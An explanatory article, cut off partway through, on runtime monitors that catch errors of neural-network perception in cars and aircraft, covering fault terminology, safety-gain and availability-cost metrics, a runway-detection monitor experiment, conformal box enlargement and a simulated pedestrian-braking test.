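# Online fault tolerance for machine-learning perception in safety-critical systems

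## What a perception monitor does, and how its benefit and cost are measured

Online fault tolerance for machine-learning perception means engineering a system to stay acceptably safe even when the neural network interpreting its sensor data makes a mistake. This network, here called the perception component, turns camera images or the distance measurements of a laser scanner (LiDAR) into an estimate of the surroundings, such as a pedestrian twelve metres ahead or a runway slightly left of centre. "Online" means during operation, rather than during design or testing. The main tool is a monitor, which runs beside the perception component and accepts or rejects its outputs.

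In *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025) organized the research around five questions a safety engineer would ask: which threats a monitor addresses, how its requirements follow from the hazards, how it detects errors, what happens after it detects one, and how to tell whether it works. They found that most of the literature deals only with detection.

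### Faults, errors and failures

The vocabulary comes from dependable computing. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes faults, errors and failures. A fault is the cause of an error, an error is a wrong internal state or output, and a failure is wrong service that reaches the user.

Suppose a team trains a pedestrian detector only on footage shot in summer. The gap in the data is a fault, which stays dormant through the summer. In January, someone in a long padded coat steps off the kerb, and the detector makes an error by reporting an empty road. If the car then fails to brake, the error has become a failure. If the person had been standing well back on the pavement, the same error would not have affected what the car did. Avižienis and colleagues point out that many errors never become failures.

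Fault tolerance is meant to keep an error from becoming a failure when faults remain in the system. Engineers can also try to keep faults out (prevention), find and repair them (removal), or estimate how many remain and what they would do (forecasting). Tolerance requires both error detection and system recovery, because an alarm doesn't prevent a failure if the car keeps driving as before. In the winter-coat case, the system could detect the error when radar returns an echo from a spot where the camera model reports empty road, and recover by braking.

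No such mechanism catches every error. Avižienis and colleagues measure this by coverage, the probability that the mechanism works given that an error has occurred. They warn that coverage depends on the assumptions behind the design. Two safeguards that engineers assume are independent may fail from the same cause, in which case the second adds little.

### Why testing before deployment is not enough

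Testing compares what a system does with what it should do. Engineers can write down what a braking controller should do. They can't do this for a pedestrian detector because nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels, so developers supply examples and the network learns a rule from them. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) still describes writing formal specifications over learned representations as an open challenge.

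The model is also opaque, so when it misses a person, no engineer can trace the mistake to a line of code and correct it. Exhaustive testing is impractical for most ordinary software, and even more so for image models, because there are about 10^7398 possible colour images of just 32 by 32 pixels. A test set samples a tiny part of this space, and rare conditions are scarce in it for the same reason that they were scarce in the training data.

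A classifier's scores are often too unreliable to show when it is likely to be wrong. A typical classifier ends in a softmax, a formula that rescales the raw scores so that they sum to one. The results look like probabilities, but a network can be wrong with a score close to one, so a rule such as "act only above 0.9" lets these mistakes through. Ferreira and colleagues list this overconfidence, along with the missing specification, the opacity and the size of the input space, among their reasons to think that offline measures will often fall short.

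Their argument establishes that some errors will survive testing, but not how many. That number limits what any monitor can achieve, and testing remains the way to estimate it.

### Where a monitor sits and what it can inspect

In the basic architecture, data flow from the sensor to the model, and from the model to a decision module that steers, brakes or lands the vehicle. The monitor reads these data and accepts or rejects each input. If the monitor accepts an input, the decision module uses the model's estimate. Otherwise, the system discards the estimate and starts a recovery action, such as braking, switching sensors or alerting a driver.

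Older monitors could be very simple. A mobile robot in a factory must not run into people, so its monitor stops it when the nearest object its laser detects is within braking distance. This rule is short enough to verify, but Ferreira and colleagues explain that it transfers poorly to a car. A car should stop for a pedestrian but only slow down a little for a moving vehicle, and because a simple laser reading does not distinguish the two, the car would have to stop for everything. Using raw pixels does not solve the problem, because no rule about brightness values can express that the car is about to hit someone. The monitor therefore has to check the perception model itself.

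A monitor can check the model's input, for example by measuring brightness or noise in an image before the model processes it. It can also use an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and rebuild images, and reject any image that comes back badly distorted, because the training data probably held few like it. A separate team can build such a monitor without changing the model, but a monitor built this way has no information about which images this particular model handles poorly.

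Some monitors address that by checking the network's activations, the numbers its hidden layers compute on the way to an answer. Developers record which values or patterns occur on training images, and the monitor rejects inputs that produce others. Researchers have not settled which layer to use. *TRIM* (2026) notes that early layers have proved more informative than the final ones for LiDAR detectors, because their finer spatial resolution suits sparse laser points. It is also unclear how much activations add. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that researchers have seldom checked whether activations improve a monitor that already makes good use of what can be observed without looking inside the network.

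A monitor can check the model's output by applying a threshold to the confidence score or testing for consistency. If a pedestrian disappears for one video frame and returns in the next, the detector probably missed them in that frame. A monitor can also compare the model's estimate of where an object is with data from a LiDAR or a second camera. This helps much less with interpreting the object, since a distance measurement cannot show whether a road sign reads 30 or 50.

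Some designers build the self-assessment into the model instead. They may train it with a "reject" option among its answers, but then changing the monitor means retraining the whole model. Or they may use Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the model several times with random parts switched off and measures how much the answers vary. The repeated runs may take too long for use in a moving vehicle.

Ferreira and colleagues decline to say which position works best, because studies use different tests and reach conflicting results. They cite their own earlier benchmark, in which several methods did poorly despite good results in the papers that introduced them. A monitor's record on one model and dataset is therefore weak evidence of how it will perform on another.

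### What the monitor is up against

The simplest threat is an error on familiar data. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) used an image classifier that misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. Such models do worse on new images of the same kind, and the images they get wrong may not look unusual.

A perception model cannot correctly label a type of object it has no category for, however clear the image. If a road-scene model has no category for dogs, for example, the system needs a recovery action when it encounters one that does not rely on a better answer from the same model.

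Changed conditions include fog, snow and darkness, which degrade the image, and familiar objects in an unfamiliar state, such as the pedestrian in winter clothing or a truck lying on its side. Removing noise from the image may help with fog, but not with the overturned truck. Sensor defects, such as dead or shifted pixels, also degrade the image, but in that case a backup sensor may restore a usable picture.

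Finally, someone may attack the model on purpose. A model can mistake black lines painted on a road for lane markings, and attackers can choose alterations that general-purpose monitors also fail to detect. Ferreira and colleagues therefore recommend specific defences wherever the hazard analysis shows that an attack is plausible.

These categories describe inputs, but some faults don't appear in the input. A flipped bit in the computer's memory can cause a wrong output for an ordinary image, which an input monitor would have no basis for rejecting.

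### Three boundaries: ODD, OOD and OMS

Most monitors enforce one of three boundaries, and the literature often blurs them.

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which engineers specify that the system should work. Torens and Gupta (2025), of the German Aerospace Center, give examples of limits such as operation between 10 am and 2 pm, a permitted altitude range, certain lighting and weather, and a geographical fence. Because engineers write these limits down, a monitor can often enforce them with explicit rules, which engineers can verify. The monitor may need data from sources other than the camera, because an image does not always show altitude or position.

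An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is unlike the data the model was trained on. A monitor may reject such inputs on the assumption that a network works well only near its training data.

Guérin and colleagues define the scope of a model *f* as the set of all inputs *x* for which *f*(*x*) equals the true answer. Any input on which the model gives a wrong output is out-of-model-scope (OMS). Two networks trained on the same images can have different scopes. Nobody can determine a model's full scope in advance, since that would require the true answer for every possible input, but on a labelled test set we can count how many images are OMS.

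A camera-based landing system shows how the three differ. If the specification requires daylight, a night image is outside the ODD even when the model finds the runway. A daylight image of a desert runway may be inside the ODD but still OOD, if every runway in the training data was surrounded by grass. A daylight image of a grassy runway may be inside the ODD and close to the training data but still OMS, because the model gets the runway's position wrong.

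Many studies have tested how well monitors detect OOD inputs. Guérin and colleagues argue that this is the wrong test, partly because OOD has no clear boundary. They brightened the images of CIFAR-10, a public collection of small photographs in ten classes, in steps, and the classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. It is unclear at which step the images became OOD. If it was the first, a perfect OOD monitor would reject about four correct outputs for every wrong one at that step.

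Even a perfect out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor misses some of a model's errors. In one experiment, researchers combined three image collections with 27 sets of OOD images and two network designs, and simulated a monitor that separated familiar from unfamiliar images perfectly. When the unfamiliar images showed new types of object, the monitor rejected a median of less than 93% of the model's errors. The results were worse for changed conditions and deliberate attacks.

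The 93% is probably too optimistic, because it depends on the mixture of images. A classifier that is right on 93.7% of ordinary pictures makes 630 errors in 10,000. If 10,000 pictures of unknown objects are added, all of which the classifier must get wrong, the ideal OOD monitor catches 10,000 errors out of 10,630, or 94%. If only 100 are added, it catches 100 out of 730, or 14%. On a road where unknown objects are rare, most of the model's errors could be on ordinary images, which an OOD monitor is designed to accept.

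OOD methods can still be useful, because the same algorithm can detect either out-of-distribution inputs or the model's errors. Guérin and colleagues mainly ask researchers to evaluate it on the errors. They therefore advise excluding training images that the model gets wrong from the data that define normal inputs for the monitor. For one simple activation monitor, this raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no loss of precision.

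Papers differ in how they use "OOD" and "out-of-model-scope" (OMS). *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) sorts monitors by the signal they use. It reserves "OOD monitor" for one that examines inputs and calls any monitor that uses activations or outputs an OMS monitor, including many that their inventors presented as OOD detectors. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) instead uses "out-of-model-scope" to mean that the model's internal representation lacks the features on which its answer should be based. By that definition, even a correct answer is out of scope if the representation lacks those features.

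### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

For the scoring itself, Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, proposed three quantities. Their general form adds up the safety and the mission progress that follow from each output. The simplest form only counts inputs, and Dario and colleagues write it as three fractions of a test set with *n* labelled inputs:

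- Safety gain (SG) = inputs on which the model is wrong and the monitor rejects, divided by *n*.
- Residual hazard (RH) = inputs on which the model is wrong and the monitor accepts, divided by *n*.
- Availability cost (AC) = inputs on which the model is right and the monitor rejects, divided by *n*.

Suppose a model processes 1,000 images and is wrong on 100. The monitor rejects 60 of the wrong outputs and 90 of the correct ones. SG is then 60/1,000 = 0.06, RH is 0.04 and AC is 0.09. The system uses the remaining 850 outputs, of which 40 are wrong, so the error rate among accepted outputs is 40/850, or about 4.7%, compared with 10% without the monitor.

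SG and RH always add up to the error rate of the unmonitored model, here 0.10, so SG cannot exceed that rate. Dividing SG by the error rate gives the share of errors the monitor catches, here 60%. Classifier research calls this share recall, and it corresponds to the older notion of coverage. Dividing AC by the share of correct outputs gives the false-alarm rate, here 90 out of 900, or 10%. Because correct outputs outnumber wrong ones nine to one, even a 10% rate means that 90 of the monitor's 150 rejections are false alarms.

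The same 1,000 images show what other monitors would score.

| Monitor | SG | RH | AC | Error rate among accepted outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects nothing | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 10% |
| Rejects 15% at random | 0.015 | 0.085 | 0.135 | 10% |
| The monitor in the example | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 4.7% |
| Rejects everything | 0.10 | 0 | 0.90 | none accepted |

A monitor that rejects every output scores best on SG and RH but makes the car unusable, while one that never intervenes scores best on AC. Overall accuracy can also favor a monitor that never intervenes. The monitor in the example gives the right verdict on 870 images, rejecting 60 errors and accepting 810 correct outputs, whereas a monitor that rejects nothing gives the right verdict on 900.

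Combining these numbers into one requires deciding how bad a missed error is compared with a needless rejection. If they are equally bad, the monitor in the example does more harm than good, since it causes 90 needless rejections to stop 60 errors. It becomes worthwhile when a missed error is more than 1.5 times as bad as a needless rejection. Above a ratio of about 20, rejecting everything is better than using this monitor, so it makes sense to switch the model off. The ratio cannot be found in a dataset because it depends on the vehicle, the situation, and how the recovery action affects people nearby.

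The random monitor in the table is a useful baseline because a monitor can remove some hazard without telling good outputs from bad, as one of Guerin and colleagues' experiments shows. They trained a small CIFAR-10 classifier, altered the lighting of the test images, and compared two monitors. One used features from inside the classifier and scored SG 0.074, RH 0.251 and AC 0.154. The other used features from a separate autoencoder and scored SG 0.184, RH 0.140 and AC 0.304.

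The classifier was thus wrong on about 32% of the images. Division shows that the monitor built on the classifier's own features rejected 23% of the wrong outputs and 23% of the right ones, so it did no better than random rejection. The autoencoder monitor rejected 57% of the wrong outputs and 45% of the right ones. That is better than random, but few operators would accept losing 45% of the right outputs. Guerin and colleagues chose these simple monitors to demonstrate the metrics, and better ones exist. Still, a safety gain of 0.074 can look like progress if it is reported without the availability cost.

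Counting inputs this way treats every error as equally dangerous. A car that reads a 30 speed-limit sign as a 20 loses a little time, while one that reads a stop sign as a 30 may enter a junction at speed, yet both errors add the same amount to the residual hazard. The count also treats every rejection as safe, which is true only if the recovery action is safe.

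## Runway detection with three monitors in series

A vision-based landing system works out an aircraft's position from camera images of the runway. In a common design, a network draws a box around the runway and the software crops the image to that box. A further step finds the runway's corners in the crop, and a geometric calculation converts them into a position. A misplaced box degrades every later step. In April 2026, Dario and colleagues published an experiment that tested monitors for the box-drawing step. They added an ODD monitor, an OOD monitor and an OMS monitor to a runway detector, and scored the monitors singly and in combination by safety gain (SG), residual hazard (RH) and availability cost (AC).

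### The detector and its test images

The detector was YOLOv5-n, a small version of a widely used network that locates objects in a single pass over the image. Its training images came from LARD, a public collection of runway pictures for landing research. The LARD training set has 12,212 synthetic images made with Google Earth. Dario and colleagues kept only the 7,868 (64%) that fell inside the chosen ODD and divided them by runway, with 22 runways for training and 5 others for validation. A random division would have put very similar pictures of the same runway in both sets and made the detector look better than it was.

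The test set had 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways, with one runway in each image. A predicted box counted as correct if the area it shared with the true box was at least 70% of the area the two covered together. Most applications require only 50%. If the detector missed the runway, or drew any box that matched no runway, the whole image counted as an error. The detector was wrong on 20.2% of the images. These errors include both missed runways and boxes that were slightly off, which count equally.

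Dario and colleagues also report that the detector found 78.1% of the runways. If each image contained one runway, the error rate would be at least 21.9%, which doesn't quite match the reported 20.2%. The calculations below use 20.2%.

### How each monitor decides

The ODD requires a runway with distinctive markings, fully visible, in clear daylight, and an aircraft inside a cone-shaped region leading down to that runway and no other. LARD has no weather records, so the ODD monitor checks only the cone. The aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway, on a descent path of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees, and within 4 degrees of the centreline. Its roll and yaw must stay within 10 degrees of zero, and its nose must point between level and 8 degrees down. The monitor rejects the image if any of these six values is out of range. The experiment took the values from the dataset, whereas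 a real aircraft would get them from satellite navigation and inertial sensors, which have errors.

The OOD monitor follows a design by Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025), described in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*. They built it for an air taxi that checks its landing pad for people, and flew it on a drone. The monitor computes four properties of each image: brightness, colour saturation, entropy (how disordered the pixel values are) and the amount of edges. For each property, Dario and colleagues fitted a curve to the values in the training images and set limits at its extremes, for example at the outermost 1%. The monitor rejects an image if any of the four values falls outside its limits. This takes little computation and needs no output from the detector, but it does not check what the image shows, so a picture of a car park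 with ordinary brightness, colour and texture would pass.

If the limits cut off 1% at each end, at most 8% of images resembling the training set should fail at least one of the four checks, but the monitor rejected 19.1% of the test images. The training set had only 22 runways, so many ordinary runways may have looked unusual.

The OMS monitor compares the detector's activations with those from past correct detections. For every runway it detects, the detector computes a list of numbers, its activations, in the last layer before the output. Dario and colleagues collected these lists from the training images and kept only the ones that led to correct detections, as Guérin and colleagues had advised. They grouped similar lists and recorded the lowest and highest value at each position in each group. These limits form a box in the space of activations, which is why the method is called box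 abstraction.

Suppose each list had only two numbers, and one group contained (2, 5), (3, 7) and (4, 6). Its box would run from 2 to 4 for the first number and from 5 to 7 for the second. The monitor would accept a new detection at (3, 6) and reject one at (3, 9), unless another group's box contained it. Grouping matters because a single box around two distant groups would also cover the empty space between them, where the detector has no record of success. Designers can also enlarge the boxes by a margin, which reduces needless rejections but lets more errors through.

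The ODD and OOD monitors run before the detector, and the OMS monitor runs after it. A rejection by any one monitor discards the image, so the order of the monitors affects the computing time but not the final totals.

### What the monitors gained and what they cost

The first three columns of figures are those of Dario and colleagues, and the last two follow from them by division.

| Monitors | SG | RH | AC | Share of images rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
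|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 20.5% | 19.6% |
| OOD | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 19.1% | 19.9% |
| OMS | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 10.6% | 18.1% |
| ODD + OOD | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 | 34.9% | 19.5% |
| ODD + OMS | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 27.7% | 17.6% |
| OOD + OMS | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 27.3% | 18.0% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 40.8% | 17.7% |

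Together, the three monitors nearly halve the residual hazard, from 0.202 to 0.105. But residual hazard falls whenever a monitor rejects more images, even at random. The landing system uses only the accepted images, and the error rate on those images falls much less, from 20.2% to 17.7%.

Counted in whole images, the system without monitors uses 2,212 outputs, of which 447 are wrong. With all three monitors, it discards 903 outputs, of which 688 were right and 215 wrong, and uses the other 1,309, of which 232 are wrong. Discarding 903 images at random would have caught about 182 errors.

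Most of the improvement comes from the OMS monitor, which by itself rejects about 11% of the images and lowers the error rate to 18.1%. Adding the other two monitors raises rejections to 41% and lowers the error rate by only another 0.4 percentage points. The ODD and OMS monitors do marginally better without the OOD monitor. Of the extra images that the OOD monitor rejects, 17.6% are errors, the same rate as among the images the other two had accepted, so on this test set it did no better than rejecting images at random.

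Dario and colleagues draw a more favourable conclusion from the table. The safety gain of a combination is close to the sum of the separate gains, which they take as a sign that the monitors complement one another. The monitors do mostly catch different errors, but so would monitors that reject at random. Separately, the three catch about 23%, 20% and 20% of the errors. Three independent monitors with those rates would together catch about 51%, and these three catch 48%.

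Part of the availability cost is defensible. The ODD monitor's AC of 0.159 comes from rejecting correct outputs on images taken outside the approach cone. The system was not specified to work there, so rejecting such an image is correct even if the detector found the runway. A badly misaligned aircraft may need to break off the landing anyway.

Accepting this removes about half of the combined AC. The detector is wrong on 19.6% of the images inside the cone. The OOD and OMS monitors reject about a quarter of the images there, but the detector is right on three-quarters of the images they reject. This lowers the error rate only to 17.7%, so the monitors perform poorly even within the domain where the system is supposed to work.

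The ODD boundary is also a weak guide to this detector's mistakes, since the detector was wrong on only 22.4% of the images outside the cone. Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *LARD 2.0*, with a newer detector and a revised cone. They trained the detector to find only runways for which the aircraft was inside the cone, and it still found 4,632 of 8,178 runways for which the aircraft was slightly outside. When they included such cases in training, it found 7,808. A developer who wants fewer needless rejections might therefore do better to widen the training data, and then the ODD, than to adjust the monitor.

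Bougacha and colleagues also criticize the original LARD images that Dario and colleagues used. They consider some of the landing scenarios unrealistic, and point out that the images cover only airports with one runway, while airports with two or more handle 80% of commercial traffic. The new version includes these airports and draws on five sources of synthetic images. A detector trained only on images from one of the flight simulators did well on images from that simulator and poorly on images from the others. LARD's test set contains some real footage, but Dario and colleagues left it out because their detector had trained only on synthetic images. The error rates in the table may therefore be a poor guide to error rates with a camera on a real aircraft.

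### When zero residual hazard means rejecting everything

For a second test, Dario and colleagues altered the same 2,212 images by adding brightness, fog, random noise and two kinds of blur, each at three levels of severity. The recorded flight data stayed the same, so only the OOD and OMS monitors could react. The OOD monitor appeared to do very well, with an RH of zero in six of the 15 settings.

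In five of those six, SG and AC add up to exactly 1, which means that the monitor rejected every image. In the sixth they add up to 0.998. A selection of the OOD monitor's results shows the pattern:

| Alteration and severity | Error rate without monitor | SG | RH | AC | Share of images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, level 3 | 60.5% | 0.605 | 0 | 0.395 | 100% |
| Defocus blur, level 2 | 42.1% | 0.421 | 0 | 0.579 | 100% |
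| Noise, level 1 | 31.9% | 0.319 | 0 | 0.679 | 99.8% |
| Fog, level 3 | 29.3% | 0.281 | 0.012 | 0.666 | 94.7% |
| Fog, level 2 | 26.1% | 0.199 | 0.062 | 0.587 | 78.6% |
| Frosted blur, level 2 | 38.6% | 0.060 | 0.327 | 0.134 | 19.4% |

The detector failed on 82% of the images with the strongest noise, so rejecting everything made sense there. But with the mildest noise it was still right on 68%, and the monitor rejected nearly all of those correct results too.

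In six of the nine settings where the OOD monitor accepted more than a few images, the error rate among accepted images was no lower than among all images. In medium fog, for example, it was about 29% for accepted images and 26% for all images. The monitor can detect that the images as a group have changed, but it is poor at identifying the ones the detector will get wrong.

Under the strongest noise, the OMS monitor caught only 6% of the errors while rejecting 46% of the correct outputs. One likely reason for the missed errors is that it examines the activations behind detected runways. If noise prevents the detector from finding any runway, the monitor has nothing to compare with the stored boxes.

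This is why Dario and colleagues recommend using both. They also argue that a high rejection rate on corrupted images is acceptable because such conditions are rare. The case for rejecting foggy images is even stronger, because the written ODD excludes fog and the ODD monitor's position check cannot detect it, so the OOD monitor enforces a part of the specification that the ODD monitor misses. But fog can persist throughout an approach and make the system unavailable for the entire landing, which is tolerable only if the crew has another way to land.

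Dario and colleagues conclude that availability is still too low for deployment in safety-critical systems, and call this a major open problem for all three types of monitor. They chose simple monitors to illustrate their categories, and better ones may increase availability.

### Should a monitor look for unfamiliar inputs or wrong outputs?

The results bear on an existing dispute over how to judge monitors. Guérin and colleagues want to judge them by the errors they catch, and regard detecting unfamiliar inputs as a substitute for that goal. A substitute can be reasonable when the real target is hard to measure, but researchers with a labelled test set can check which outputs are wrong, so they don't need one.

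The boundary between in-distribution and OOD images is also hard to define. Images have so many dimensions that even ordinary test images almost always lie outside the region spanned by the training images, so researchers must choose where to draw the boundary. Asking people to pick out the strange images doesn't solve this problem, because an image that is hard for a person may be easy for a network.

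Besides simulating a perfect OOD monitor, Guérin and colleagues compared six published monitors across 54 combinations of images and networks. The ranking depended on whether they counted errors caught or unfamiliar images caught. A box-abstraction monitor was clearly the most cautious of the six by the first measure but not by the second, so an engineer who chose a monitor by its OOD score could pick the wrong one. Five of the six monitors needed a rejection threshold, and Guérin and colleagues gave each the best threshold for the test data. Nobody could do that in service, so the comparison is better evidence of how the monitors rank than of how well they would perform.

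OOD researchers have a partial answer to this criticism. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), a survey, describes most work in the field as concerned with new types of object. For these, the two questions have the same answer, because any label the model gives is wrong. The survey also offers a broader definition of OOD inputs, as those to which a model cannot generalize or should not be made to. This ties the definition more closely to the limits of a particular model, but it does not help with errors on familiar objects, which were the main point of the criticism.

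Some later work has adopted the error-based view, including *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to choose rejection thresholds. Other work has kept the older framing. Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues (2024), for example, describe the purpose of *Monitizer*, their tool for tuning and comparing monitors, as detecting OOD inputs. The argument continued with *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025).

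Ferreira and colleagues also qualify their criticism in a later survey. They still hold that errors are what count, but say that the type of threat matters too, since a monitor may catch errors in fog and miss those on new objects. They want engineers to test a monitor on every threat the hazard analysis identifies.

In the runway experiment, 21.5% of the predictions the OOD monitor rejected on ordinary test images were wrong, barely more than the 20.2% in the whole set, as critics of OOD monitoring would expect. On noisy images, the monitor designed to catch errors did worse than chance, and only a crude check on the image itself worked. It seems right to score every monitor by the errors it catches, while still using input checks for conditions that also disable the other monitors.

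### An early warning from 2021

Doubts about published monitors predate this dispute. *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues, 2021) used 79 datasets to test three monitors that had done well in the papers introducing them. One was based on reconstructing the input image, another was an early box-abstraction monitor, and the third, ODIN, used the classifier's adjusted confidence. The datasets covered new types of object, noise, sensor defects, changed conditions and deliberate attacks.

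The main score was a correlation that ranges from −1 for a monitor that is always wrong, through 0 for random guessing, to 1 for a perfect one. Most results were close to zero. On one pair of traffic-sign collections, ODIN rejected every unfamiliar sign but also 99% of the familiar ones, so it scored 0.03. The box monitor rejected every image in a test with heavy snow. Results also varied widely with the conditions. The reconstruction monitor scored 0.81 on traffic signs in heavy snow and −0.28 on the same signs in heavy fog. Across all 79 datasets, no monitor was significantly better than the others.

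These results differed from the original ones partly because the original papers had tested only new types of object, two of them by withholding a class or two from a single image collection. ODIN's inventors had also tuned it on unfamiliar images, whereas Ferreira and colleagues tuned all three on familiar images only, because engineers cannot know in advance what a system will encounter.

The benchmark is now mainly of historical interest. It used a very small classifier, with about 100,000 parameters, and its paper acknowledges that larger networks might give different results. The box monitor in the runway experiment did better than chance on ordinary images, catching 20% of errors while rejecting 8% of correct outputs. The experiment's detector, images and scoring all differ from the benchmark's, so comparing the results can't show how much the method has improved. However, the problem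 of monitors rejecting nearly everything reappeared in 2026.

### Checking the geometry of the runway

The three monitors in the landing experiment do not use the runway's known shape. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) uses that shape to check the later step, in which a network locates the four runway corners. It adapts a method that satellite-navigation receivers use to find faulty signals.

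For each runway corner, the network predicts a position in the image and the uncertainty of that prediction. The software finds the aircraft position and orientation that best fit all four corners, then calculates where the corners should appear from that position and orientation. If the predicted corners lie much further from these points than the predicted uncertainties allow, the monitor rejects them. Four corners supply eight coordinates, and position and orientation together have six unknowns, so the check has only two degrees of freedom.

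To test it, Valentin and colleagues took LARD images and shifted the far end of the runway by 184 metres, imitating a mistake the network had made. No plausible aircraft position fits both the true near end and the false far end, and the check clearly separated the altered cases from the normal ones. The check is less effective when the corner errors are correlated. If all four corners move together in a way that is consistent with some other aircraft position, the monitor accepts a wrong answer.

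The test used one kind of artificial error, so it doesn't give a safety gain that can be compared with those in the table. The method also needs accurate coordinates for every runway. Bougacha and colleagues found that an open worldwide database was usually off by a few metres, and they had to correct it before labelling their images.

### Enlarging the box instead of rejecting it

Conformal prediction is an alternative to rejecting an uncertain output. It widens the output until it contains the truth in a chosen share of cases. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol et al., 2025) applies it to the runway box because a box can overlap the runway very well and still cut off a corner. The next step then works from an incomplete picture, and the position estimate becomes unreliable if fewer than three corners are visible.

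The method starts with a trained detector and labelled calibration images that the detector has not trained on. For each image, the developer measures how far the true left edge of the runway lies outside the predicted left edge. The developer then sorts these errors to find the margin that would have covered nearly all of them. From then on, the system moves every predicted left edge outward by that margin. The other three sides each have their own margin, found and applied in the same way. A margin can be a fixed number of pixels or a fraction of the predicted box's size.

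Let α be the share of boxes allowed to miss part of the runway. Each side gets a quarter of this allowance, because four misses of α/4 cannot add up to more than α. With *n* calibration images, the margin for a side is the error that ranks (1 − α/4)(*n* + 1), rounded up, when counting from the smallest. The result is a guarantee:

P(the true box lies inside the enlarged box) ≥ 1 − α

Zouzou and colleagues chose α = 0.3, so each side could miss in 7.5% of cases. With 199 calibration images, for example, the margin would be the 185th smallest error. Across two detectors and both types of margin, the enlarged boxes contained the whole runway in 74% to 77% of cases, compared with a target of 70%. The excess probably comes from dividing α by four, which is cautious when several sides fail on the same image. The boxes grew by an average factor of 1.11 to 1.16 in length, or roughly a quarter to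 a third in area.

The original detectors scored about 1% on a measure that counts a detection only if the box contains the entire runway, and the enlarged versions scored between 53% and 57%. On the usual measure, which requires only a good overlap, the original detectors scored 97% and 98%, so that measure did not show a defect that matters for landing. Enlarging the boxes lowered those scores by at most about four percentage points.

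The system rejects no images, but its looser crop can make the corners harder to locate precisely. With a 70% target, up to 30% of boxes can still cut off part of the runway, which seems far too many for a landing aid. A 99% target would require setting each margin by the worst 0.25% of errors, which takes at least 399 calibration images and could make the boxes much larger.

The guarantee assumes that calibration and operational images are exchangeable, meaning that they could be shuffled together without changing the statistics. Calibrating in clear weather therefore gives no guarantee in fog. Successive frames of one approach resemble each other far more than images drawn at random, so misses may come in long runs. Because 70% is an average over all images, coverage could be much higher for near runways and much lower for distant ones.

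The guarantee also applies only to runways that the detector has found. If the detector misses a runway altogether, there is no box to enlarge, so the landing system would still need another way to detect the miss.

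## Pedestrian braking and drone landing: monitors judged by accidents avoided

Dario and colleagues counted a slightly misplaced box and a completely missed runway as the same error, which keeps the scoring simple, but the two could have very different consequences for an aircraft. Two experiments from 2022 looked at consequences directly, one with a simulated car that had to stop for a pedestrian and the other with a failing drone that had to find a place to land. In both experiments, the monitor looked good when judged by the errors it caught, and much worse when judged by what happened to the vehicle.

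### Safety and mission returns

Guerin and colleagues used these experiments to demonstrate the general form of safety gain (SG), residual hazard (RH) and availability cost (AC). This form starts with two scores for every moment of operation. The safety reward measures how safe the situation is, so it drops sharply when a car hits someone. The mission reward measures progress, for example with a point for each moment the car is moving. Each model output has a safety return and a mission return, which are the sums of these rewards from the next moment to the end of the run. An output can therefore have a low safety return because of a collision several seconds later.

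Let *f* be the model, (*f*, *m*) the model with its monitor, and *g* an imaginary model that is always right. S is the safety return, M is the mission return, and E is the average over all situations in the operational design domain (ODD), weighted by how often they occur. Then:

- SG = E[S(*f*, *m*) − S(*f*)], the safety that the monitor adds.
- RH = E[S(*g*) − S(*f*, *m*)], the safety still missing compared with perfect perception.
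- AC = E[M(*f*) − M(*f*, *m*)], the progress that the monitor takes away.

SG and RH still add up to the hazard of the unmonitored model. But SG can now be negative, because rejecting the model's answer may lead to a worse outcome than using it. The simple fractions of a test set are the special case in which every accepted error reduces safety by one unit and every needless rejection reduces progress by one unit.

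Suppose a monitor raises one false alarm, at step two of a ten-step drive. Counting inputs gives an AC of 0.1. If the car stops at the alarm and stays stopped, it loses the remaining eight steps and AC is 0.8. If it hesitates for only one step, AC is 0.1. How much of the drive is lost to a false alarm depends on the recovery action, which the input count leaves out.

In their definitions, Guerin and colleagues assume that the vehicle would behave safely and complete its mission if perception were perfect, so the measures attribute all the hazard to perception rather than to a bad planner. They also assume that what happens next depends only on the current situation and the action taken. In practice nobody can average over every situation, so researchers use a labelled test set and assume that it represents the ODD. They also need a way to estimate the returns, such as a simulator, and a poor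 simulator gives poor estimates.

### Braking for a pedestrian in a simulator

The driving experiment used the CARLA simulator. A car drives along a city street for a few seconds until a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars. A YOLOv5 detector draws boxes around the people it finds, and the car brakes if a box overlaps a danger zone in front of it. Guerin and colleagues ran this scene 53 times, for 220 frames each, with twelve kinds of image damage, including smoke, rain, sun flare, shifted pixels, missing patches and swapped colour channels. Most kinds were applied at several strengths.

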